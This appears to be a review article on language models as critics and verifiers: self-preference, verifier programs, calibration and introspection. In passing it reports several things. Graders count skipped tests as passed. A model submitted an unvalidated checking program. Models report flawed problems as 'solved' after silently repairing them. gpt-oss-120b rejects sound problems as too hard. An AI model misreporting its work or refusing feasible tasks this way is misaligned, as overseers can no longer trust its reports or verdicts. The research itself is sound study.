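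Models found wrongly included items in answer keys six to seven times as often as they found missing ones, so having a model review an answer key is not a reliable way to fix it. Missing items are harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of them rather than read them in the key.

Chen and colleagues ran each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discarded the set if it rejected the program. This cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. Replacing each wrong expected output with the output of a correct program produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets. Both methods need a correct solution, so they don't help a critic without one.

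*VerifierBench* tested 19 models on larger tasks of this kind. Each model received a task's instructions and wrote a program to check whether an AI agent had completed the task. The 222 tasks included calling software tools, updating a customer's records and repairing code. The researchers ran the checking programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and attempts to cheat.

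Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Even the programs from GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected about a third of the valid solutions.

Four of the models also judged the university-level proofs in AdvancedMathBench, where they made fewer mistakes of this kind:

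| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid solutions accepted by its programs | Invalid solutions rejected by its programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 68.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 61.6% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 65.5% | 79.2% |

The tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of writing the standard. But all four models shifted in the same direction, and Opus 4.8 went from passing most bad work to rejecting a third of the good work.

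In the detailed records, which cover nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. Such a program gets a perfect score for catching errors on that task.

In one banking task, an agent had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The rules allowed the agent to look up the customer's past disputes, but GPT-6 Astra's checking program left this lookup off its list of permitted actions, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried the program on its own solution, which didn't include the lookup. That attempt also failed, because the model had used up its test runs, and the model submitted a program that had never accepted a correct solution.

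Programs accepted a larger share of valid solutions when there were fewer ways to do the task. On average, they accepted 79.2% when they only had to check which tools an agent had called and with what inputs. They accepted 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks that changed records or other data.

The benchmarks that supplied the tasks also contained faulty standards. *VerifierBench* started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because their original checking programs were defective. In 35 of those, the program counted skipped tests as passed, so it could accept untested work.

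## Are models worse at judging their own answers?

Models are usually worse at judging their own answers. In most comparisons so far, they accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, and they gain less from filtering their own work than from filtering another model's. The most likely reason is that whatever misled a model when it wrote an answer misleads it again when it judges that answer. There is much weaker evidence that models favor an answer because they recognize it as their own.

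Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can make a mistake in an answer and notice it on rereading, as PaLM-2-L did with the razors. Luo and colleagues expected self-critique to be hard, because a model that could see the flaw in an answer shouldn't have given that answer. Their argument applies better to mistakes caused by a false belief, which the model still holds when it judges the answer.

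### The first comparisons

Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2 models of different sizes judge their own answers and each other's. Larger models were better at judging their own answers to the GSM8K word problems. On TruthfulQA, self-critique was close to chance at every size. On the HumanEval programs, models of all sizes did badly.

They suggest that models get GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions wrong for different reasons. A wrong answer to a GSM8K word problem usually comes from a slip in reasoning or arithmetic, which the model may catch when it checks the answer. On TruthfulQA, a model that has learned the myth that lightning never strikes twice in the same place will rely on it both when answering and when judging its answer.

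The choice of wrong answers probably made self-critique look worse. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmark used each generator's most frequent wrong answer, so a model judging itself faced the mistake it was most prone to make. Another model might not have been prone to that mistake at all.

Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, presumably because small models make more obvious errors. So if a large model does worse on its own answers than on a small model's, it may be bad at spotting its own errors in particular, or its errors may be hard for anyone to spot.

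Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different critics on the same generator's answers. Stronger models were better critics overall, but some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers as well as the stronger model did, or better. UltraCM, the 13-billion-parameter model trained as a critic, came close to GPT-4 at judging GPT-4's answers. Hard-to-spot errors can't explain these results, because the critics in each comparison judged the same answers.

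Some of these reversals might be due to chance or to differences in how strict the critics were. The eight generators supplied about 480 answers each on average, and with so many pairs of models to compare, a few reversals would occur by chance. Critics were scored by F1 for detecting errors, so a weaker critic could also have outscored a stronger one just by rejecting more answers.

### Judging within and across model families

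Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 37 open models, including base models, trained only to predict text, and post-trained models, trained further to follow instructions or reason. The main comparison used the 21 post-trained models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from the other families.

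The verifier gain, which is the rise in accuracy from discarding the answers a critic rejects, was smallest when models judged their own answers. It was slightly larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at answering questions gained no more from self-critique than weaker models did. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

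Some of this would happen even if no model were biased. A strong model makes few errors, so self-critique has little to remove. But its cross-family average includes answers from models with as few as half a billion parameters, which leave many more errors to filter out. *Variation in Verification* found that strong generators' errors are also harder to spot, so a strong model should accept a larger share of its own errors than of a weak model's.

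Lu and colleagues addressed the question more directly by measuring how similar the critic and generator were. For the three smallest models in each family, they converted every solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close two models' solutions to the same problems were on average. Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators that were more similar to them, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

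A second analysis used a different measure of similarity, the probability that the critic would assign to the generator's text. Some text, such as Llama 3's short, conventional answers, is predictable for every model, so the analysis subtracted the average across all critics for each generator's text. Critics that assigned unusually high probability to a generator's text after this adjustment again accepted more of that generator's errors.

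This second version is more convincing because it mostly compares critics on the same generator's answers, which largely cancels out differences in how hard the errors are to find. It doesn't cancel out differences in how lenient the critics are. Two models that write alike may also make the same mistakes, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the critic was swayed by the writing or shared the error.

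### Why reasoning models gain so little

The older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained something from self-critique. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose models reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem, so a separate check adds little.

To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families.

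A model's TNR on its own answers can depend on when it checks them, even if it is equally good at finding its errors each time. Suppose a model's first drafts contain 30 wrong answers out of 100, and it can find and fix half of them by checking. If it checks only after it has finished, its self-critique rejects 15 of the 30 wrong answers, a TNR of 50%. If it checks while solving, it submits 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Those 15 are the errors it can't detect, so a separate round of self-critique rejects none of them, and its TNR is zero.

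The phrase count is only indirect evidence. A model can write "wait" out of habit without checking anything, and the four families also differ in accuracy, training data and answer length. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking as it goes and see whether separate self-critique starts to help.

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which raised their answer accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-critique, but they became more useful as critics of models from other families, with Qwen3 improving especially. These results would fit with training having taught the models to check their work as they answer, or with it having just left them with fewer and subtler errors.

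Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models as their own critics and recommend a critic that "thinks differently" from the generator. For someone choosing a critic for an existing generator, the results on similarity support this advice better than the family averages, which mix strong and weak generators.

### Separating self-preference from hard errors

*AudioProcessBench* tests how well critics mark reasoning about audio recordings, step by step. Six of the critics had also written some of that reasoning, and four of the six scored lower on their own reasoning than on other models'. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics overall. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, scored higher on their own reasoning.

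These raw differences don't account for how hard each model's errors are to find. Phi-4-Multimodal was weak at answering the questions, so its errors may have been obvious to every critic, including itself, while the stronger models' errors may have been hard for any critic to spot. The results therefore don't establish that any of the six models is especially bad at judging its own answers.

The remedy is to check how other critics do on the same answers. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, do this with a formula of the kind that economists call a difference in differences:

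self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for the others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for the others)

Nine models each carried out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. Three models then scored the work from 0 to 10 without being told who had done it. These are scores for quality, not verdicts on correctness, but the logic is the same. Two of the three judges were also contestants, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its result can be worked out from the published averages:

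| | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average score for the other eight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 7.90 | 5.05 | 2.85 |
| The other two judges | 8.11 | 6.09 | 2.02 |
| Self-preference | | | 0.83 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores its own work more leniently than it scores other models' work. It gives itself 0.21 points less than the other judges do (first column), but it gives the other eight models about a point less. The difference, a self-preference of 0.83, is roughly twice its lead over the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, which both of the other judges put first. Grok 4.5, the only other judge that was also a contestant, had a self-preference of 0.11.

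The same calculation works for verdicts. Suppose a critic accepts 50% of its own wrong answers and 30% of other models', a gap of 20 points. If other critics accept 45% of that model's wrong answers and 28% of the rest, their gap is 17 points. Those 17 points reflect errors that are hard for critics in general to catch, which leaves 3 points for self-preference.

The formula assumes that a strict judge lowers every model's score by the same amount, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. It scored the other models between 0.37 and 1.82 points lower than the other two judges did, and was harshest on Opus 5. It also ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether Sol recognised the style of its own model family or disagreed with the other judges about quality. Sol may give higher scores for something its family does well,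 such as avoiding overclaiming. According to the three judges, Sol and Luna had the lowest rates of overclaiming of all nine models.

A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *K-Bench* cannot show whether it is, because the benchmark's requests have no reference answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, where a model favours its own answer even though the other is better. Much of the self-preference they found in capable models was justified, but the harmful kind persisted, mainly on questions the model had got wrong.

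### Shared mistakes, familiar text and recognised authorship

Harmful self-preference can arise in at least three ways, and each calls for a different control. In the pen example, the model forgot that every fourth pen is free and answered $36 instead of $27:

| Explanation | Why the model accepts its own $36 | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | It overlooks the free pens again | Have it solve the problem again without seeing the answer |
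| Familiar text | The solution reads the way it would have written it, and so seems sound | Reword the solution but keep the mistake |
| Recognised authorship | It can tell that the solution is its own and sides with it | Keep the solution but change who is said to have written it |

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on shared mistakes. It tested six fairly small open models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding. The models judged their own answers poorly: they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, and their average balanced accuracy was between 52% and 60%, depending on the dataset.

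To test whether models judge their own errors differently, Jin and colleagues gave all six critics the same 20,394 wrong answers, written by the six models, without saying which model wrote each one. Their statistical analysis adjusted for some critics being more lenient and some generators' errors being more persuasive, as the difference in differences does. Even so, each critic's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. A critic that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

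Jin and colleagues then tested whether this was just a general preference among the critics for their own answers. They took 1,200 answers, half of them right, and compared how often each critic accepted its own answers and other models'. On average, the critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, but for right answers the gap was 10.5 points. The difference between the two gaps is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), so they conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain the result.

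The evidence for that difference is weaker than the evidence for the main result. One model, Gemma-4-E4B, had a difference of 26 points. The average for the other five was 3.3 points, and two of them favoured their own right answers more than their own wrong ones. Critics also accept most right answers, whether or not the answers are their own, which leaves less room for a preference to show. Measuring the difference in odds makes some allowance for this, and by that measure it isn't statistically reliable for any of the six models.

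Shared mistakes can explain a model's preference for its own answers even if that preference includes correct ones. A model that tends to give the same answer each time it is asked a question will agree with its own answers whether they are right or wrong, so it will accept more of both even if it doesn't favor them for being its own.

A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 questions that the models had answered wrongly and had the models answer them again. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right. In 75.7% of cases, the model repeated the original mistake or gave an answer compatible with it. The models couldn't see their first attempts, so familiar wording and recognised authorship can't have contributed to these results.

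Solving the question again is therefore a poor substitute for judging the answer. When Jin and colleagues accepted an answer if it matched the model's second attempt, they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% under ordinary self-critique. But medical images may be an especially bad case. For five models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on a sample of medical questions than on questions about everyday images.

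Lu and colleagues found that critics accept more errors in text that is more predictable to them, which is the closest evidence on whether familiarity makes critics lenient. Rewording solutions while keeping their mistakes would show whether the wording itself matters. If it does, critics should accept fewer of their own errors after the rewording.

### Does it matter whether a model knows an answer is its own?

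In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it, and that the two are correlated. But the models were comparing the quality of texts, where taste matters more than it does in checking whether a sum is right.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for the same tendency in tasks that a program could check. Four mid-priced models wrote texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. The program selected drafts that broke a rule and, for each draft, an edit that fixed the error without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then saw the edit in the same conversation and decided whether to accept it. A model from another family made the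 same decision without the conversation history.

If models defend their own work, they should reject more of these good edits to their own drafts than other models do. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign of self-preference but was too small to rule out a modest one.

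The comparison is also uneven. The four models that wrote the drafts each rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, but the models they were compared with rejected between 9% and 44%. A model therefore seems to favor its own draft more when it is compared with a lenient model than with a strict one. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model judge each draft, which would make the comparison more even.

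The task itself may explain why self-preference didn't appear. An author that had overlooked a rule didn't need to find the error, because the edit pointed to it. That takes away most of the opportunity for a shared mistake. What remains is any reluctance to have one's own work corrected, and these models showed little of that. When authors did reject a good edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were objections to the edit, and only one was a preference for the original. (GPT-4o mini, one of the four authors, classified the reasons, and a stated reason need not be the real one.)

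*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own choice differently when told that another model made it. Claude first chose the better of two answers in tests designed to mislead it, for instance by adding invented citations to the wrong answer. It then reviewed its choice for bias and decided again. The two versions of the experiment differed only in whether the instructions described that choice as the model's own or a different model's. Across seven kinds of bias, with 500 examples of each, the results of the two versions never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

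So telling this model that a judgment was its own made almost no difference. But Yin and colleagues labelled a judgment rather than an answer, and they showed the model only which option had been chosen, without the reasoning, so it had no writing of its own to recognise. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model judges an answer more leniently when it recognises its own style.

### Helping a model see what it missed

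If shared mistakes are the main problem, hiding the author's name won't solve it, and neither will asking the model to look again. The model needs a check that doesn't lead it through the same mistake. Jin and colleagues designed a procedure for this, called MirageCheck, which uses only the original model. It reviews answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which produces a rival.
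2. It compares the two answers without the image and writes a neutral question that would decide between them. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask which side the shadow is on.
3. A fresh copy of the model sees only the image and the new question, and records what it observes.
4. Another fresh copy matches the observation to one of the two answers without knowing which was the original. The original stays accepted only if it is the one chosen.

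This lowered the average false acceptance rate to 39.5%, and average balanced accuracy rose from about 55.5% to 61.2%. Some of the drop in false acceptance came from greater strictness, but the rise in balanced accuracy shows that the models, though still weak critics, also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues also had the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-critique, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Across the five datasets, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong after the last round and the model judged them correct, while at most 6% had been corrected. With MirageCheck, final accuracy was 41.3%, so the better critic prevented the decline but didn't make the models better at answering the questions.

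## Do critique scores show whether a model knows when it is wrong?

A good self-critique score shows that a model can, to some degree, tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself, because another model that reads the same question and answer can usually judge the answer about as well.

A verdict is also only one of four things researchers collect to measure self-assessment. Here they are for the pen question, where the right price is $27 and the model often answers $36:

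| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a finished answer | The model rereads its $36 and writes "incorrect" | Whether it rejects more of its wrong answers than its right ones | How sure it is |
| Stated probability | The model answers $36 and adds "80% sure" | Whether its confidence matches its results and drops when it is wrong | Whether the number comes from checking the answer or from habit |
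| Forecast before answering | The model reads the question and writes "90%" | Whether it can tell which questions it will get right | Whether it would notice a particular mistake |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 40 of 100 samples give $27 and 32 give $36 | How much its answers vary | Whether the most common answer is right |

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its results, so that when it gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, 80% of them are. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same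 probability.

Here are three made-up models that each get 90 of 100 questions right:

| Model | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| B | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 70% on 20 answers (14 right) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| C | 70% on the 90 right answers, 60% on the 10 wrong ones | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.117 |

Researchers compute the calibration error by grouping answers with similar probabilities, finding the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For model C, the error is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33.

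AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off for acceptance changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is given a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it depends on both calibration and discrimination. A lower Brier score is better.

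Model A's confidence scores don help a user find its ten errors. Model C's scores are much too low, but a user who discarded every answer scored below 65% would remove exactly the ten wrong ones.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether answers were right, then applied it to a new set of questions. Rescaling its probabilities with 5% of the new data cut the calibration error from 0.105 to 0.031, while AUROC stayed at 0.896. This rescaling leaves the order of the answers essentially unchanged, so it can't help a model that ranks them badly.

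A verdict works like a probability with only two possible values, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Critique scores therefore measure discrimination but not calibration. By this measure, the models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images could barely detect their own errors.

### How well models predict their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced two of the standard measures in this research. To measure P(True), researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, then read off the probability it assigns to the answer being true. P(IK), short for "I know", predicts whether the model will get a question right, without using a proposed answer. According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 paper showed that models could accurately estimate whether their answers to multiple-choice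 questions were correct.

Many newer studies simply ask the model for a number. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared one model's probabilities of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
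| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's probabilities add up to about 54 solved conjectures, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% every time. It often treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof.

The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. Trying only the conjectures the model rated at 70% or more would have kept six of the nine solutions and avoided 61 of the 87 attempts. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate.

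Models' forecasts of their own success on programming tasks follow the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 Python tasks. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task before making its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

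In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. They earned $1 for each accepted task they solved and lost $1 for each one they failed. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. After a few jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the offers and its profits rose, although its AUROC hadn't improved. It could already partly distinguish the tasks it would solve from those it would fail, so a stricter cut-off was enough. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit.

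Models do not always assess themselves better after seeing their own work. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their probability of success after every step of longer software repairs, and again after submitting a solution. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

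Reasoning models did no better than the others in that experiment. They did do better in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), where the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. The two experiments used different tasks and measures. Correlation also ignores the overall level of confidence, so a model that is always 20 points too confident can still have a correlation of 1.

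*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to mark doubtful answers. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of scores and was better calibrated.

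### Judging is worst where answers vary most

Luo and colleagues compared critique accuracy with their certainty score, which is lowest when a model's two most common answers are nearly tied. They used the questions they had before filtering for their final benchmark, so the set included easy and very hard ones. The PaLM-2 models judged answers more accurately when certainty was higher.

This is a problem for self-critique because models also give more wrong answers when their certainty is low, so their verdicts are least reliable on the questions that most need checking.

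A hard question can make a model's answers vary and also make any answer to it difficult for any critic to judge, so the result doesn't show that a critic detects its own uncertainty. Luo and colleagues read the result as a sign of question difficulty.

Disagreement among samples is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, and it requires no critique. For PaLM-2 and ChatGPT, Luo and colleagues applied their self-critique filter only when the certainty score was below 1. If the logarithm is base 2, the second most common answer then had more than half as many votes as the first. For GPT-4, they set the limit at 2, which would mean more than a quarter as many votes.

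Agreement among samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a model overlooks the free pens in nearly every sample, it will look certain of $36. Jin and colleagues' models tended to repeat their mistakes, so they would often have looked certain too.

### When a model notices a flaw and still reports a solution

A model's verdict can also fail to reflect what it has noticed, as Yang and Wang found in their October 2026 study of impossible engineering problems. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems, and the two problems in each pair differed in only one number or assumption. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million. Yang and Wang asked the models to solve each problem without warning them that some were flawed. The models ended each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

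In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows that this end has moved down by 2.84 mm. Four models responded in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".
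- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

The last three all count as failures to reject the problem, but Fable 5.1 indicated that its answer didn't fit the problem as stated. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 made 11 such repairs in total. The models mentioned six in the "reason" field of their structured answers and the other five only in the surrounding text. The status alone therefore understates how often these models detected a flaw in the problem.

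The reverse also happens. The small open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also rejected 14 of the sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. Its correct rejections show no sign that it noticed a flaw.

Some failures were real oversights. AI raters, whose judgments no human checked, found that in 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 had made the calculation that showed the problem was impossible but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Lack of skill can't explain all the failures either, since Opus 4.8 solved the sound version in 25 pairs but rejected only five of the matching impossible versions.

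The study also used separate prompts for solving, for critiquing and for checking premises on a set of easier problems, which 13 of the models completed. For the critique task, the researchers planted one wrong step in a worked solution. For the premise task, they gave the models problems with missing, contradictory or impossible data, first without a warning and then with an instruction to check for flaws and a "flawed" status to report. Six of the models did as follows:

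| Model | Problems solved (of 52) | Planted errors caught (of 21) | Faulty problems rejected, no warning (of 20) | Faulty problems rejected, with warning (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 or more | 21 | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 20 | 7 | 15 |

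Opus 4.8 caught every planted error when asked to look for one, but without a warning it accepted 14 of the 20 faulty problems. A critique prompt tells the model that there may be an error, so a high critique score doesn't show that the model will notice an error while solving a problem. A model can also be much better at judging solutions than at producing them. gpt-oss-120b caught 20 of 21 planted errors and rejected no sound solutions, although it could solve only about a fifth of the problems. That result comes from a small sample of errors, all of them planted.

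On the harder problems, offering a "flawed" status made Opus 4.8 reject every impossible version, but the number of sound versions the model solved fell from 24 to 19. For Sonnet 5.5, that number fell from 29 to 25.

The scores can also be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or its behaviour varies that much.

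### Self-knowledge or solving the problem again?

A model that rejects its own answer of $36 may have recalculated the price and got $27. An outside critic can do the same, so this doesn't require self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test. If a model has special access to its own state, it should assess itself better than another model that sees the same text.

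Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison on the academic exam MMLU. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own answers were right, and also which of each other's were. In one version, the predictor saw the answer, as a critic does. In the other, it saw only the question and had to forecast success. These are the AUROC scores:

| Predictor | Qwen's success, answer hidden | Llama's success, answer hidden | Qwen's answers, shown | Llama's answers, shown |
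|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When shown Llama's answers, Qwen judged them much more accurately than Llama did. Qwen also scores higher on the exam (83.5% against 78.3%), so it probably knew the right answer more often. One would expect this if critics judge by working out the answer again.

Hiding the answer removes most of that advantage. Averaging over the two targets also cancels out any general difference in skill between the predictors. On this average, models predict their own correctness better than the other model does by about 0.01 when answers are hidden, and worse by about 0.02 when answers are shown. Two comparisons of smaller models with hidden answers also favour self-prediction, each by an average of 0.01 or less. Differences this small could be chance, and Xiao and colleagues conclude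 that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

Without any training, a strong model was usually the best predictor of whether an answer was correct. Of five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best at judging the answers of all five, including its own. It scored 0.844 on Mistral-7B's answers, while Mistral-7B scored 0.633 on its own.

Qwen3-8B also predicted its own correctness better after training on graded answers from eight models (AUROC 0.867) than after training on only its own (0.835). The larger training set may explain some of the improvement, but a model that relied on private self-knowledge should have learned little from other models' graded answers.

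A model might contain information about its own correctness that other models lack, even if its verdicts don't reflect it. Ashuach and colleagues looked for such information in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states a model computes while reading a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then tried the same prediction with the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question.

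On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. But on factual questions, the models were right or wrong together about 80% of the time, so signs that one model will succeed also predict another's success. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own states gave a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics. This makes sense if a factual answer depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is.

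On two sets of factual questions, the advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, even after the researchers added a larger fourth model to the comparison. The published figures imply that for Gemma-2-9B on one of these sets, the score rose from about 0.50 to about 0.53, which is still close to guessing. Choosing only questions where the models' results differ also handicaps the outside model, because signs of its own success then lead to wrong predictions about the other model. The result is therefore better evidence that such information exists than of how much there is.

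*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own success rates in different subjects. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their results. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own results almost as well, at 0.40. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.62, perhaps partly because averaging removes noise. The models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, so there was little self-knowledge to find in this case.

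Other experiments find a self-advantage in predicting behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. This held even for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering and so had no private reasoning to draw on. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also describes work by Ackerman in which models could sometimes predict their own answers. Neither result shows that a model can recognise its errors, since it could correctly predict that it will answer $36 and still wrongly judge that answer to be right.
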